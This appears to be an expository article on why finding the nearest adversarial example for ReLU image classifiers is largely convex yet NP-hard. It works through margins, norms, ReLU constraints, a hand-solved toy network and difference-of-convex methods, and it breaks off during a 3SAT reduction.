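# Convexity of adversarial example generation for piecewise-linear neural networks

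## The problem of finding the nearest adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Typically, a network that labelled an image correctly mislabels it after its pixel values are shifted by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described the effect in image classifiers and posed the search for such inputs as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the input.

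The difficulty of an optimisation problem depends heavily on whether it is convex, a geometric property defined below. For piecewise-linear networks, most of the problem of finding the nearest adversarial example is convex, but the non-convex part makes it NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

### Logits, margins and attacks

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and computes a score for each of $K$ classes. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The scores $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$ are called logits, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit. Many networks also apply a softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities but keeps their order, so the label stays the same.

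Let $y$ be the correct class. The margin against a rival class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x).$$

If the correct class has logit 5.0 and the two rivals have 3.5 and 1.0, the margins are 1.5 and 4.0, and the network classifies the input correctly. An attack succeeds at a changed input $x'$ when at least one margin there is zero or negative. Counting a tie as a success is a useful convention because, if the margin had to be strictly negative, successful inputs could get closer and closer to the boundary between two classes without any of them being the closest.

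An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label $t$. A targeted attack therefore has to make the logit $z_t(x')$ at least as large as every other logit. The condition $m_t(x') \le 0$ is not enough, because a third class may have a larger logit than both $y$ and $t$. Running a good targeted attack against each wrong class and keeping the closest result gives a good untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the direct untargeted attack as a more efficient and often less accurate substitute for this procedure.

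Which adversarial example is nearest depends on how distance is measured, and the literature mostly uses the $L_p$ norms. Suppose an attack changes three pixels by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest single change, 0.2. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the changes, 0.4, and the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length, about 0.245. Some attacks instead minimise the number of changed pixels, here 3, which is called the $L_0$ distance although it is not a true norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception exactly.

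### Two forms of the problem

The first form fixes the goal of misclassification and minimises the distance:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{j \neq y} m_j(x') \le 0, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

The value $d^*(x)$ is the minimal perturbation. Other papers use different names for it or for close variants of it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses "minimum adversarial distortion", *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses "decision boundary distance", and *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses "pointwise robustness".

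The second form fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ and drives the margin as low as it will go inside the ball of that radius:

$$v(\varepsilon) = \min_{x'} \; \min_{j \neq y} m_j(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 100 attack implementations and sorts attacks into the same two families, which it calls MinNorm and FixedBudget.

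Solving the second form at several values of $\varepsilon$ also solves the first. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so $v(\varepsilon)$ can only fall or stay level as $\varepsilon$ grows. It is zero or below exactly when some successful input lies within distance $\varepsilon$. The minimal perturbation is therefore the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which $v(\varepsilon) \le 0$, and binary search finds it to any precision. For example, if an attack is already known at distance 0.2, the first step is to solve the second form at 0.1. If the lowest margin there is still positive, the minimal perturbation lies between 0.1 and 0.2; if not, it is at most 0.1. Each round halves the interval, so eight rounds bring its width below 0.001. The search uses only the sign of $v(\varepsilon)$, so a method that determines whether an attack exists within $\varepsilon$ is enough.

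Converting minimum-norm results to fixed-budget ones requires no search. To compare its minimum-norm attack with fixed-budget attacks, *σ-zero* (2024) discards every perturbation larger than the budget. The minimal perturbation is in this sense more informative, because knowing $d^*$ for every test image gives the fraction of images that survive at every budget, which Cinà and colleagues plot as a curve of accuracy against $\varepsilon$.

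All of this assumes a correct solution to the second form, which is hard to find because the problem is not convex.

### Convex sets and convex functions

A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment joining its tips passes outside it.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. A bowl-shaped graph meets this condition, but a graph with two valleys separated by a ridge does not, because the line between the valley floors passes below the ridge.

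A convex optimisation problem asks for the minimum of a convex function over a convex set. In such a problem a local optimum, meaning a point that no nearby allowed point improves on, is also the best point overall. To see why, suppose that $a$ is a local optimum of the function $g$ and that some allowed point $b$, perhaps far away, has a lower value. Walk from $a$ towards $b$ in a straight line. Every point on the way is allowed, because the set is convex. After a fraction $s$ of the walk, convexity of the function gives

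$$g\big(a + s(b-a)\big) \le (1-s)\,g(a) + s\,g(b) < g(a).$$

This holds for every $s > 0$, however small, so there are better allowed points arbitrarily close to $a$, and $a$ is not a local optimum. The argument requires both kinds of convexity. If the allowed set were not convex, the path could leave it, and if the objective were not convex, its value could rise along the path before falling.

An attacker can therefore trust a method that only ever improves on its current position, such as gradient descent, when the problem is convex, but on a non-convex problem it may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

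### The original formulation

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the problem in the first form, with a target label $l$ and a perturbation $r$: minimise $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r) = l$ and $x + r \in [0,1]^n$, where $f$ is the function from an image to its label. The awkward part is the condition on the label. A label stays constant and then jumps, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. They replaced the condition with a penalty:

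$$\text{minimise} \quad c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The loss is a smooth measure of how far the network is from predicting $l$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily distance is penalized. When $c$ is high, the optimal perturbation is close to zero, and it grows as $c$ is lowered until the label changes. A line search tuned $c$, solving the problem again at each trial value. Each problem was solved with box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps each pixel within fixed limits.

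The original paper states that the penalty method would give the exact solution if the loss were convex, but gives only an approximation for neural networks, which are in general not convex. With a convex loss, the whole penalised objective is convex, so L-BFGS can reach its true minimum, and varying $c$ traces the best trade-off between distance and loss. With a real network, L-BFGS may settle in a local minimum at any value of $c$, and the line search cannot detect this. Bastani and colleagues later described the penalised problem as an instance of convex optimisation, which contradicts the original paper. The distance and the pixel limits are convex, but the loss in general is not.

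Later attacks kept the penalty but changed its form. Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalty functions, and one of the best was also one of the simplest. It is essentially a margin, the largest rival logit minus the target's logit, with negative values set to zero.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose an attack returns a misclassified image at distance 0.06. Anyone can confirm the misclassification by running the network once, so the minimal perturbation $d^*$ is at most 0.06. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on $d^*$, but it gives no reason to think that the bound is the smallest possible distance.

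A lower bound on $d^*$ requires a statement about every point in a ball around the original input. For example, a proof that no input within 0.03 changes the label shows that $d^*$ is more than 0.03. Failing to find an attack within 0.03 does not show this, because the search may have missed one.

Heuristic attacks search without proving that their answer is the best, so they supply only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Pooling many attacks tightens the bound, but it is still an upper bound. The reference optimum in *AttackBench* is the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image, and Cinà and colleagues accordingly call it an empirical estimate. Computing a lower bound as well brackets the true distance, though the two bounds need not meet. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019)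 finds each bound by binary search. The search for the upper bound uses projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the result back into the ball of allowed perturbations, and the search for the lower bound uses a simplified convex version of the network.

An exact attack brings together the lower and upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) start with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound from a heuristic attack. They then use Reluplex, a solver for piecewise-linear networks, to check whether any adversarial example exists within a distance between the two bounds. Reluplex either proves that none exists, which raises the lower bound, or finds one, which reduces the upper bound. They repeat this until the gap is under 0.001. If the solver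 runs out of time first, the upper bound still comes from a real adversarial example, but there is no guarantee that it is the nearest.

The difference matters most to people who build defences. If a new training method raises the distance at which an attack succeeds from 0.06 to 0.18, the nearest adversarial example may have moved farther away, or it may be as close as before and the attack may have become worse at finding it. Both distances are upper bounds, so they cannot show which happened. A lower bound for the defended network that exceeds the upper bound for the undefended one would prove that the nearest adversarial example is farther away.

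Defensive distillation is the standard example of a defence that later attacks broke. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image they tried. Carlini and colleagues also report that attacks had already broken more than half of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

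Bastani and colleagues showed the same thing in one experiment. Using LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they counted the test images for which each of three attacks found an adversarial example within 20 brightness levels out of 255, in the $L_\infty$ norm. The fast signed-gradient attack, which takes a single step, succeeded on one image in 10,000. L-BFGS succeeded on 1.32% of images, and their own attack, based on linear programming, on 7.15%. They then fine-tuned copies of the network for two rounds on the adversarial examples from each of the two better attacks and measured again.

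| Network | Vulnerable images found by L-BFGS | Vulnerable images found by linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Fine-tuned on linear-programming examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The network trained against L-BFGS is the most robust of the three when measured with L-BFGS, with a quarter fewer vulnerable images than the original, but it has hardly improved when measured with the stronger attack. The 5.03% in the last row is also only the share of vulnerable images that one attack found. The true share could be higher, and the experiment gives no upper bound on it.

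### ReLUs and linear regions

Exact attacks are possible because many networks are piecewise linear. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A typical network alternates layers of ReLUs with affine maps, which are weighted sums plus constants.

At a given network input, each ReLU is either active, meaning its own input is positive, or inactive. The list of these states is the activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, every ReLU is either the identity or the constant zero, both of which are affine, so the network is a single affine function. The set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. For instance, in a network with two inputs, two first-layer ReLUs switch on and off along two straight lines, and if the lines cross, they divide the plane into four regions.

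Papers define "linear region" differently. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs with one activation pattern an activation region. They use "linear region" for a connected piece of input space on which the network's gradient is continuous. Such a piece can contain several merged activation regions, for example when a whole layer outputs zero and the states of the earlier ReLUs no longer affect the output. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several further definitions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions are always convex and point out that merged ones need not be, so the choice of definition matters. In the sections that follow, "linear region" means an activation region.

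Each linear region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. The input to each first-layer ReLU is an affine function of $x$, so requiring that ReLU to be active, or inactive, restricts $x$ to a half-space. With the first layer's states fixed, the inputs to the second layer are also affine in $x$, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Within a region, every margin is affine in $x$, so the points where a given margin is zero or negative also form a convex set. The set of all successful attacks is the union of these sets over all regions and rivals, and such a union is usually not convex.

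## Which constraints are convex and which are not

A formulation in terms of the changed input $x'$ alone puts the whole network inside one condition on the margin, which hides the problem's structure. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) instead uses variables for the input and the output of every hidden unit, with constraints that tie each layer's variables to those of the layer before. Values that satisfy all of these constraints are exactly the values the network computes at some allowed input, so the set of attacks is unchanged. This replaces the single condition with many smaller ones, each simple enough to test for convexity.

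An intersection of convex sets is convex, so the problem would be convex if every constraint on the list were convex. The table shows which constraints are not convex.

| Constraint | Convex? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $L_p$ distance at most $\varepsilon$, with $p \ge 1$ | Yes | Triangle inequality |
| $L_0$ distance, or $L_p$ with $p < 1$ | No | A midpoint can be farther away than both endpoints |
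| Each pixel between 0 and 1 | Yes | Two linear inequalities per pixel |
| Each pixel a whole number of brightness levels | No | Gaps between the levels |
| Affine layer, including convolution and average pooling | Yes | Linear equalities |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU or max pooling | No | The graph has a bend |
| A given target class has the largest logit | Yes | $K-1$ linear inequalities |
| Some wrong class has a logit at least as large as the correct one | No | Union of $K-1$ half-spaces |

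### Distance and pixel values

The set of perturbations of length at most $\varepsilon$ is convex in any $L_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$. By the triangle inequality, the midpoint of two such perturbations $r$ and $s$ has length at most $\tfrac12\|r\| + \tfrac12\|s\| \le \varepsilon$, and every other point between them also has length at most $\varepsilon$. The $L_\infty$ ball is a pair of linear inequalities for each pixel. The $L_1$ ball also becomes linear if each pixel gets an extra variable that is at least as large as the pixel's change in either direction, with the sum of these variables at most $\varepsilon$. The squared $L_2$ distance is quadratic. When all the other constraints are linear, finding the nearest attack is therefore a linear program for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ and a convex quadratic program for $L_2$ (Croce and Hein, 2018, *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*).

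The triangle inequality fails for $p < 1$. With $p = \tfrac12$ and two pixels, the perturbations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have length 1, but their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ has length $(\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.5})^2 = 2$, so the set of perturbations of length at most 1 is not convex. The midpoint is also longer under the $L_0$ distance, because each of the two perturbations changes one pixel and the midpoint changes both. Carlini and Wagner treat $L_0$ separately for a different reason, which is that it is not differentiable and so does not suit gradient descent. A function can be convex without being differentiable everywhere, as the absolute value is.

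Once an attacker has decided which pixels may change, the $L_0$ constraint becomes a set of linear equalities that hold the other pixels fixed. The constraint is hard only because the attacker must choose those pixels. An image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so there are about 80 million ways to choose three. Carlini and Wagner's $L_0$ attack avoids trying every set by repeatedly running their $L_2$ attack and freezing the pixels that matter least. They say the final set of pixels may not be the smallest possible.

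Real images add another non-convex constraint, which most attacks ignore. A pixel in an ordinary image file must have a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255, with no values allowed in between. Attacks usually solve the problem with continuous pixels and round the answer, which can undo the attack if the margin was barely above zero. Bastani and colleagues found that this happened often, and during fine-tuning they required the winning logit to lead by at least 3.0. This stricter requirement is still a set of linear inequalities, so it keeps the constraints convex. With L-BFGS, they could require a lead of only 0.15 before the method began to miss many attacks, and rounding then spoiled 8.3% of the examples it found on the MNIST training set. Carlini and Wagner instead repair a spoiled attack by searching the neighbouring whole-number images, changing one pixel at a time, and report that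 this search never failed.

Lower bounds still hold when pixel values must be whole numbers. Images with whole-number pixel values are a subset of the continuous ones, so a proof that no continuous image within 0.03 changes the label covers them too.

### The misclassification condition

Requiring the network to output label $t$ is a highly non-linear constraint on the image, as Carlini and Wagner note, but almost all of the non-linearity comes from the hidden layers. With the logits as variables, the constraint is that $z_t \ge z_j$ for each of the other $K-1$ classes, and these linear inequalities define a convex set. Comparing softmax probabilities instead would define the same set, but the constraints would not be in the linear form that a solver needs.

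An untargeted attack only needs some wrong class to match or beat the correct one, and this constraint is not convex because any of several classes can satisfy it. Suppose the correct class has logit 2. The attack succeeds when the logits of two wrong classes are $(3, 0)$ or $(0, 3)$, but fails at their midpoint, $(1.5, 1.5)$.

Attacking each rival class separately avoids the union, and each of these problems needs only the single inequality $m_j(x') \le 0$. The attack still succeeds if a third class has the largest logit, because the input is misclassified anyway. Methods that prove robustness also split the problem by class. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, solve one linear program per wrong class. *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (2020) treats a network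 as robust at an input if the lowest margin is positive in every subproblem.

This means solving nine problems for ten digits and 999 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of classes, but researchers still reduce it. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes per image on ImageNet, and Bastani and colleagues target only the class with the second-highest score. Either shortcut can miss the class whose region is nearest, in which case the result is only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

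### Taking the ReLU apart

A ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ contributes the constraint $h = \max(z, 0)$, which is not convex. The points $(z, h) = (-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ satisfy it, but their midpoint, $(0, 0.5)$, does not, since a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0. The ReLU is a convex function, but that guarantees only that the region on and above its graph is convex, and the equality constraint allows only points on the graph.

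Raghunathan and colleagues identify these equalities as the source of the non-convexity in the attack on a fixed rival class, and replace each one with three conditions:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h(h - z) = 0.$$

The product is zero only if $h$ equals 0 or $z$, and the two inequalities then force $h$ to be the larger of these. The inequalities are linear, and together they describe the convex wedge on and above the graph of $\max(z, 0)$. Only the product condition is non-convex. Given the two inequalities, it is equivalent to the upper bound $h \le \max(z, 0)$. The points $(z, h) = (-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ satisfy this bound, but their midpoint $(0, 0.5)$ violates it. Convex relaxations keep the wedge and loosen the upper bound. The triangle relaxation replaces the bound with a straight line, and the semidefinite relaxation weakens the product condition.

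Bastani and colleagues describe the same structure in terms of logic. They build the whole attack out of linear equalities and inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and encode a ReLU as

$$(z < 0 \ \text{and}\ h = 0) \quad \text{or} \quad (z \ge 0 \ \text{and}\ h = z).$$

Joining two convex constraints with "and" intersects their sets, which preserves convexity. Joining them with "or" takes the union, which may not be convex. For example, the points $(-3, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$ both satisfy "$x \ge 0$ or $y \ge 0$", but their midpoint $(-1, -1)$ does not. Some unions are convex, such as "$x \le 0$ or $x \ge 0$", which allows the whole line.

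Choosing one side of every "or" leaves a convex problem. Bastani and colleagues' attack does this by keeping each ReLU in its state at the original input. Finding the nearest adversarial example with certainty would in principle require considering every combination of choices. The "or" between rival classes multiplies the number of combinations by $K-1$, but each ReLU can double it, so a network with 50 ReLUs has up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations of ReLU states.

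The constraints for other piecewise-linear units also split into a convex part and a nonconvex part. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, so its output must be at least as large as every input, which is a convex constraint, and no larger than the largest input, which is a nonconvex one. The nonconvex constraint is an "or" over the inputs, with four branches for a two-by-two window. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant $a$ instead of setting them to zero, computes $\max(z, az)$, and its constraints split in the same way.

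### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with one input $x$ between $-3$ and 3, three ReLUs and two classes:

$$h_1 = \max(x + 3,\, 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(-x - 0.5,\, 0), \qquad h_3 = \max(-x - 0.9,\, 0).$$

Its margin is

$$g(x) = 5 - h_1 - 6h_2 + 4h_3.$$

The starting input is 0, where $h_1 = 3$ and the other two units output zero. The margin there is 2, so the network classifies the input correctly. Because the input is a single number, every $L_p$ norm gives the same distance, $|x' - x|$.

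The bends of $h_2$ and $h_3$, at $-0.5$ and $-0.9$, divide the range into three linear regions.

| Linear region | Active ReLUs | Margin | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3$ to $-0.9$ | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $x + 1.4$ | $-3$ to $-1.4$ |
| $-0.9$ to $-0.5$ | $h_1, h_2$ | $5x + 5$ | None |
| $-0.5$ to $3$ | $h_1$ | $2 - x$ | $2$ to $3$ |

The adversarial set consists of the intervals $[-3, -1.4]$ and $[2, 3]$. It is not convex, because the starting input, $x = 0$, lies between them and is not an attack. The nearest attack is $x' = -1.4$, so the minimal perturbation is 1.4. An attacker who searches only to the right finds a perturbation of 2 instead.

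The opposite attack on the same network has a convex target set. At $x = 3$ the margin is $-1$ and the network predicts the rival class. An attacker starting there who wants the first class needs a margin of at least zero, which holds on the interval from $-1.4$ to 2. The nearest such point is 2, at distance 1. The interval crosses all three linear regions, so it is a union of three pieces, which join to form a convex set. A network's target set can therefore be convex for attacks from one class and non-convex for attacks from the other.

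The input to $h_1$, $x + 3$, is never negative in the allowed range, so the equality $h_1 = \max(x + 3, 0)$ reduces to the linear equality $h_1 = x + 3$, which is convex. A ReLU whose input is never positive also gives a linear constraint, because its output is always zero. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can take either sign within the allowed set, contributes a non-convex constraint.

Which neurons are unstable depends on the size of the ball. Within 0.5 of the starting input, $h_2$ and $h_3$ never switch on, so the margin is $2 - x$ and its lowest value is 1.5. For a radius between 0.5 and 0.9, only $h_2$ is unstable, and beyond 0.9 both are. For a first-layer ReLU with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the input to the ReLU ranges over exactly $w \cdot x + b \pm \varepsilon \|w\|_1$ in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, ignoring the pixel limits. In deeper layers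 a solver usually has to use estimated ranges, and a loose estimate can make a stable neuron look unstable.

In a larger network, the adversarial set is again a union of such pieces, each a polytope in many dimensions. Croce and Hein describe a piece with one linear inequality for each hidden neuron, which fixes the region, and $K-1$ more, which require a particular class to have the highest score there. The piece is still a polytope after the pixel limits are added. Many pieces may be empty, like the middle row above.

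Wong and Kolter describe the set of logits that perturbations within the budget can produce as non-convex and therefore hard to optimise over. In the worked network, however, the margins reachable from the allowed inputs form the interval from $-1.6$ to 2.5, which is convex. The reachable values of any single margin also form an interval, since a continuous function on a connected set takes every value between its lowest and highest. Knowing this does not help the attacker, who is trying to compute the interval's lower end. Non-convexity is thus only part of the difficulty, because the solver also has no short list of linear inequalities from which to compute the lowest margin.

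### Units that raise the margin and units that lower it

Not every unstable neuron needs its non-convex constraint. In a network with one hidden layer, the margin against a given rival has the form

$$m = b + \sum_i w_i h_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight from unit $i$ to the correct class's logit minus its weight to the rival's. The sign of $w_i$ determines which half of the ReLU constraint matters.

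When $w_i$ is positive, increasing $h_i$ raises the margin $m$, so an attacker who wants a low margin gains nothing from an output that is too large. If a solver finds values with $m \le 0$ in which $h_i$ exceeds its true value, lowering $h_i$ to the true value lowers $m$ further, so the input is a real attack. The upper limit on $h_i$ can therefore be dropped, and the convex conditions $h_i \ge 0$ and $h_i \ge z$ are enough.

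If $w_i$ is negative, the unit lowers the margin, so the attacker wants its output to be as large as possible. Only the non-convex upper limit keeps the output from being too large. In the worked network, dropping that limit for $h_2$ would allow $h_2 = \tfrac13$ at $x = 0$, where the true output is zero. The margin would then be $2 - 6 \cdot \tfrac13 = 0$, and the solver would report a nonexistent attack at distance zero.

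Of the three ReLUs in the worked network, only $h_2$ needs a non-convex constraint, because $h_1$ is stable and $h_3$ raises the margin. Two linear programs, one for each state of $h_2$, cover every case. The nearest attack is 2 with $h_2$ inactive and $-1.4$ with $h_2$ active.

The signs must be worked out separately for each rival class, because the same unit can raise the margin against one class and lower it against another. They also reverse when the attack direction is reversed. For the attack from $x = 3$, $h_3$ needs the upper limit and $h_2$ does not. The target set of this attack is still convex, so the sign rule is sufficient but not necessary for convexity.

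Grouping the units by sign gives

$$m = \Big(b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i h_i\Big) - \sum_{w_i < 0} |w_i|\, h_i.$$

Each $h_i$ is convex because it is the maximum of two affine functions of the input. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is also convex, so the margin is one convex function minus another. On the allowed range of the worked network, these two functions are $2 - x + 4h_3$ and $6h_2$.

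### Purely convex and purely concave margins

If no unstable unit lowers the margin, the subtracted part is affine and the margin is convex. The inputs where the margin is zero or below then form a convex set, and the exact attack for that rival class is a convex program, which is linear for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$. Input-convex networks restrict the signs of their weights to preserve this convexity across many layers.

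If instead no unstable unit raises the margin, the margin is concave, meaning that the straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. The attack is then non-convex, but the lowest margin over a polytope always occurs at a vertex. This is because any point of the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices. By concavity, the margin at that point is at least the same weighted average of the vertices' margins, which is at least the smallest of those margins.

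An attacker with a fixed budget therefore needs to check only the vertices of the ball. In $d$ dimensions an $L_1$ ball has $2d$ vertices, each of which corresponds to changing one pixel, up or down, by the full budget. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so checking every vertex takes 1,568 runs of the network. It also follows that some nearest $L_1$ attack on a concave margin changes only one pixel, provided the pixel limits do not cut into the ball. An $L_\infty$ ball has $2^d$ vertices, because every pixel can go up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. For an MNIST image that is about $10^{236}$ vertices.

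A problem with many vertices can still be easy. A linear margin has its minimum at one of the same $2^d$ points, and the attacker finds it immediately by moving each pixel in the direction that lowers the margin. This method can fail for a concave margin, because the best direction for one pixel may depend on where the others have moved.

Removing $h_3$ from the worked network gives an example with a concave margin, $5 - h_1 - 6h_2$. A ball around the starting input has two vertices, $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. As the ball grows, the margin first reaches zero at the left vertex, when it is at $-1$. The attacks still form two separate intervals, $[-3, -1]$ and $[2, 3]$, so the problem is non-convex but easy to solve, at least in one dimension.

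### Deeper networks

In a deeper network a hidden unit can affect the margin along several paths, raising it through one and lowering it through another, so there may be no single sign to assign to it. The difference of two convex functions survives. Suppose a second-layer ReLU has the input $h_a - h_b$, where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are first-layer outputs. Then

$$\max(h_a - h_b,\, 0) = \max(h_a, h_b) - h_b,$$

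and both terms on the right are convex. *Piecewise Linear Regression via a Difference of Convex Functions* (2020) uses an identity of this kind to prove, one layer at a time, that every unit in a ReLU network is such a difference. Its bound on the slopes of the two convex parts grows at each layer with the sum of the absolute weights. The parts can therefore be much steeper than the network itself, with most of their slopes cancelling in the subtraction.

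Several papers reach the same difference of convex functions through tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum plays the role of addition. *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls the difference a tropical rational function, and *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) uses it to compute the decision boundary, where the two convex functions are equal. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024) states that every continuous piecewise-linear function is a difference of two convex ones and that ReLU networks can represent all of them. Having this form therefore does not indicate that a network is easy to attack.

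This form allows an algorithm that keeps the first convex function and replaces the subtracted one with its tangent at the current point. A tangent to a convex function never lies above it, so subtracting the tangent gives a convex function that is at least as large as the margin everywhere. Any input where this substitute is zero or below is a real attack, so the new problem is a convex restriction of the original one. The algorithm solves this problem, takes a new tangent at the solution, and repeats. According to *Difference of Convex (DC) approach for neural network approximation* (2026), each step is a linear program when the units are ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, and earlier researchers have used the method to compute adversarial attacks.

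*DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce the size of these programs. The paper studies optimisation problems in which a trained network replaces an intensive computation, but its result applies to any ReLU network. For each hidden neuron, one variable $h$ and the two linear inequalities $h \ge z$ and $h \ge 0$ are enough to describe both convex functions exactly, at any depth. With more than one layer, an over-large first-layer output can allow a second-layer output to be too small, but the formulas for the two convex functions include a penalty on every earlier output that is at least as large as any resulting gain. The network's non-convexity is confined to the subtraction of one convex function from the other, where the tangent approximates it.

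The result depends on where the first tangent is taken. In the worked network, the subtracted function is $6h_2$, which is flat at the starting input, so its tangent there is zero. The substitute for the margin is then $2 - x + 4h_3$, which is at most zero only when $x \ge 2$, and the method returns the attack at distance 2. If the method starts from $x = -0.6$, where $h_2$ is active, the tangent is $6(-x - 0.5)$, the substitute is $5 + 5x + 4h_3$, and the method finds the nearest attack, at $x = -1.4$. Sreekumar and colleagues therefore describe DCEmbed as a local heuristic.

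### Why a penalty does not help

Szegedy and colleagues, and many later attackers, replaced the misclassification condition with a penalty, which only moves the non-convexity from the constraints into the objective. The cross-entropy loss, a common penalty, is convex in the logits, but the logits of a ReLU network are not affine functions of the image, so the loss is generally not convex in the image.

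Carlini and Wagner's margin penalty shows the effect in the worked network. With a weight of 2 on the penalty, the attacker minimises

$$|x'| + 2\max\big(g(x'),\, 0\big).$$

This objective equals 4 at the starting input. To the right, it falls steadily to 2 at $x' = 2$ and then rises again. To the left, it rises to 5.5 at $x' = -0.5$ and then falls to 1.4 at $x' = -1.4$. The two attacks are now separate local minima with a peak between them, so a method that only moves downhill from the starting input ends at $x' = 2$, where the objective is higher than at $x' = -1.4$.

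Carlini and Wagner say that for some weight the penalised problem has the same best solution as the original, and in the worked network any weight above 1 is enough. But the two problems share only that solution, and the penalised one is no easier to solve. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, and restart it from several random points to make this less likely. A margin penalty is convex whenever the margin is, so the penalty method avoids this difficulty when the constrained problem was already convex.

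Penalising the ReLU constraints has the same result. Liu and Dvorkin (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, who use a network to predict electricity prices when scheduling the demand of data centres, keep the linear conditions $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ and move the product $h(h - z)$ into the objective. In the worked network, the false attack with $x = 0$ and $h_2 = \tfrac13$ would then incur a charge of $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac56 \approx 0.28$ times the penalty weight. Every remaining constraint is linear. Writing $v = h - z$, the penalty for one unit is

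$$hv = \tfrac14 (h + v)^2 - \tfrac14 (h - v)^2,$$

again a difference of two convex functions. Liu and Dvorkin solve the problem with repeated tangents and give a rule for choosing the penalty weight. They aim for a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, because finding the global optimum is NP-hard.

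## What proofs say about worst cases and typical networks

The number of possible combinations of ReLU states grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. This growth alone does not prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm might not need to check most of the combinations. The evidence against such an algorithm comes from complexity theory.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is also NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them.

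Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP. For attacks, the yes-or-no problem is whether some input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original has a margin of zero or less.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

The usual proof starts from 3SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-complete. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes every clause true. If every such formula can be turned into a network that has an attack exactly when the formula has a solution, then deciding whether a network has an attack is at least as hard as 3SAT.

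Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "Not" is the affine function $1 - x$. "Or" takes one ReLU:

$$1 - \max(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3,\, 0),$$

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "and", the network adds up the clause outputs, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

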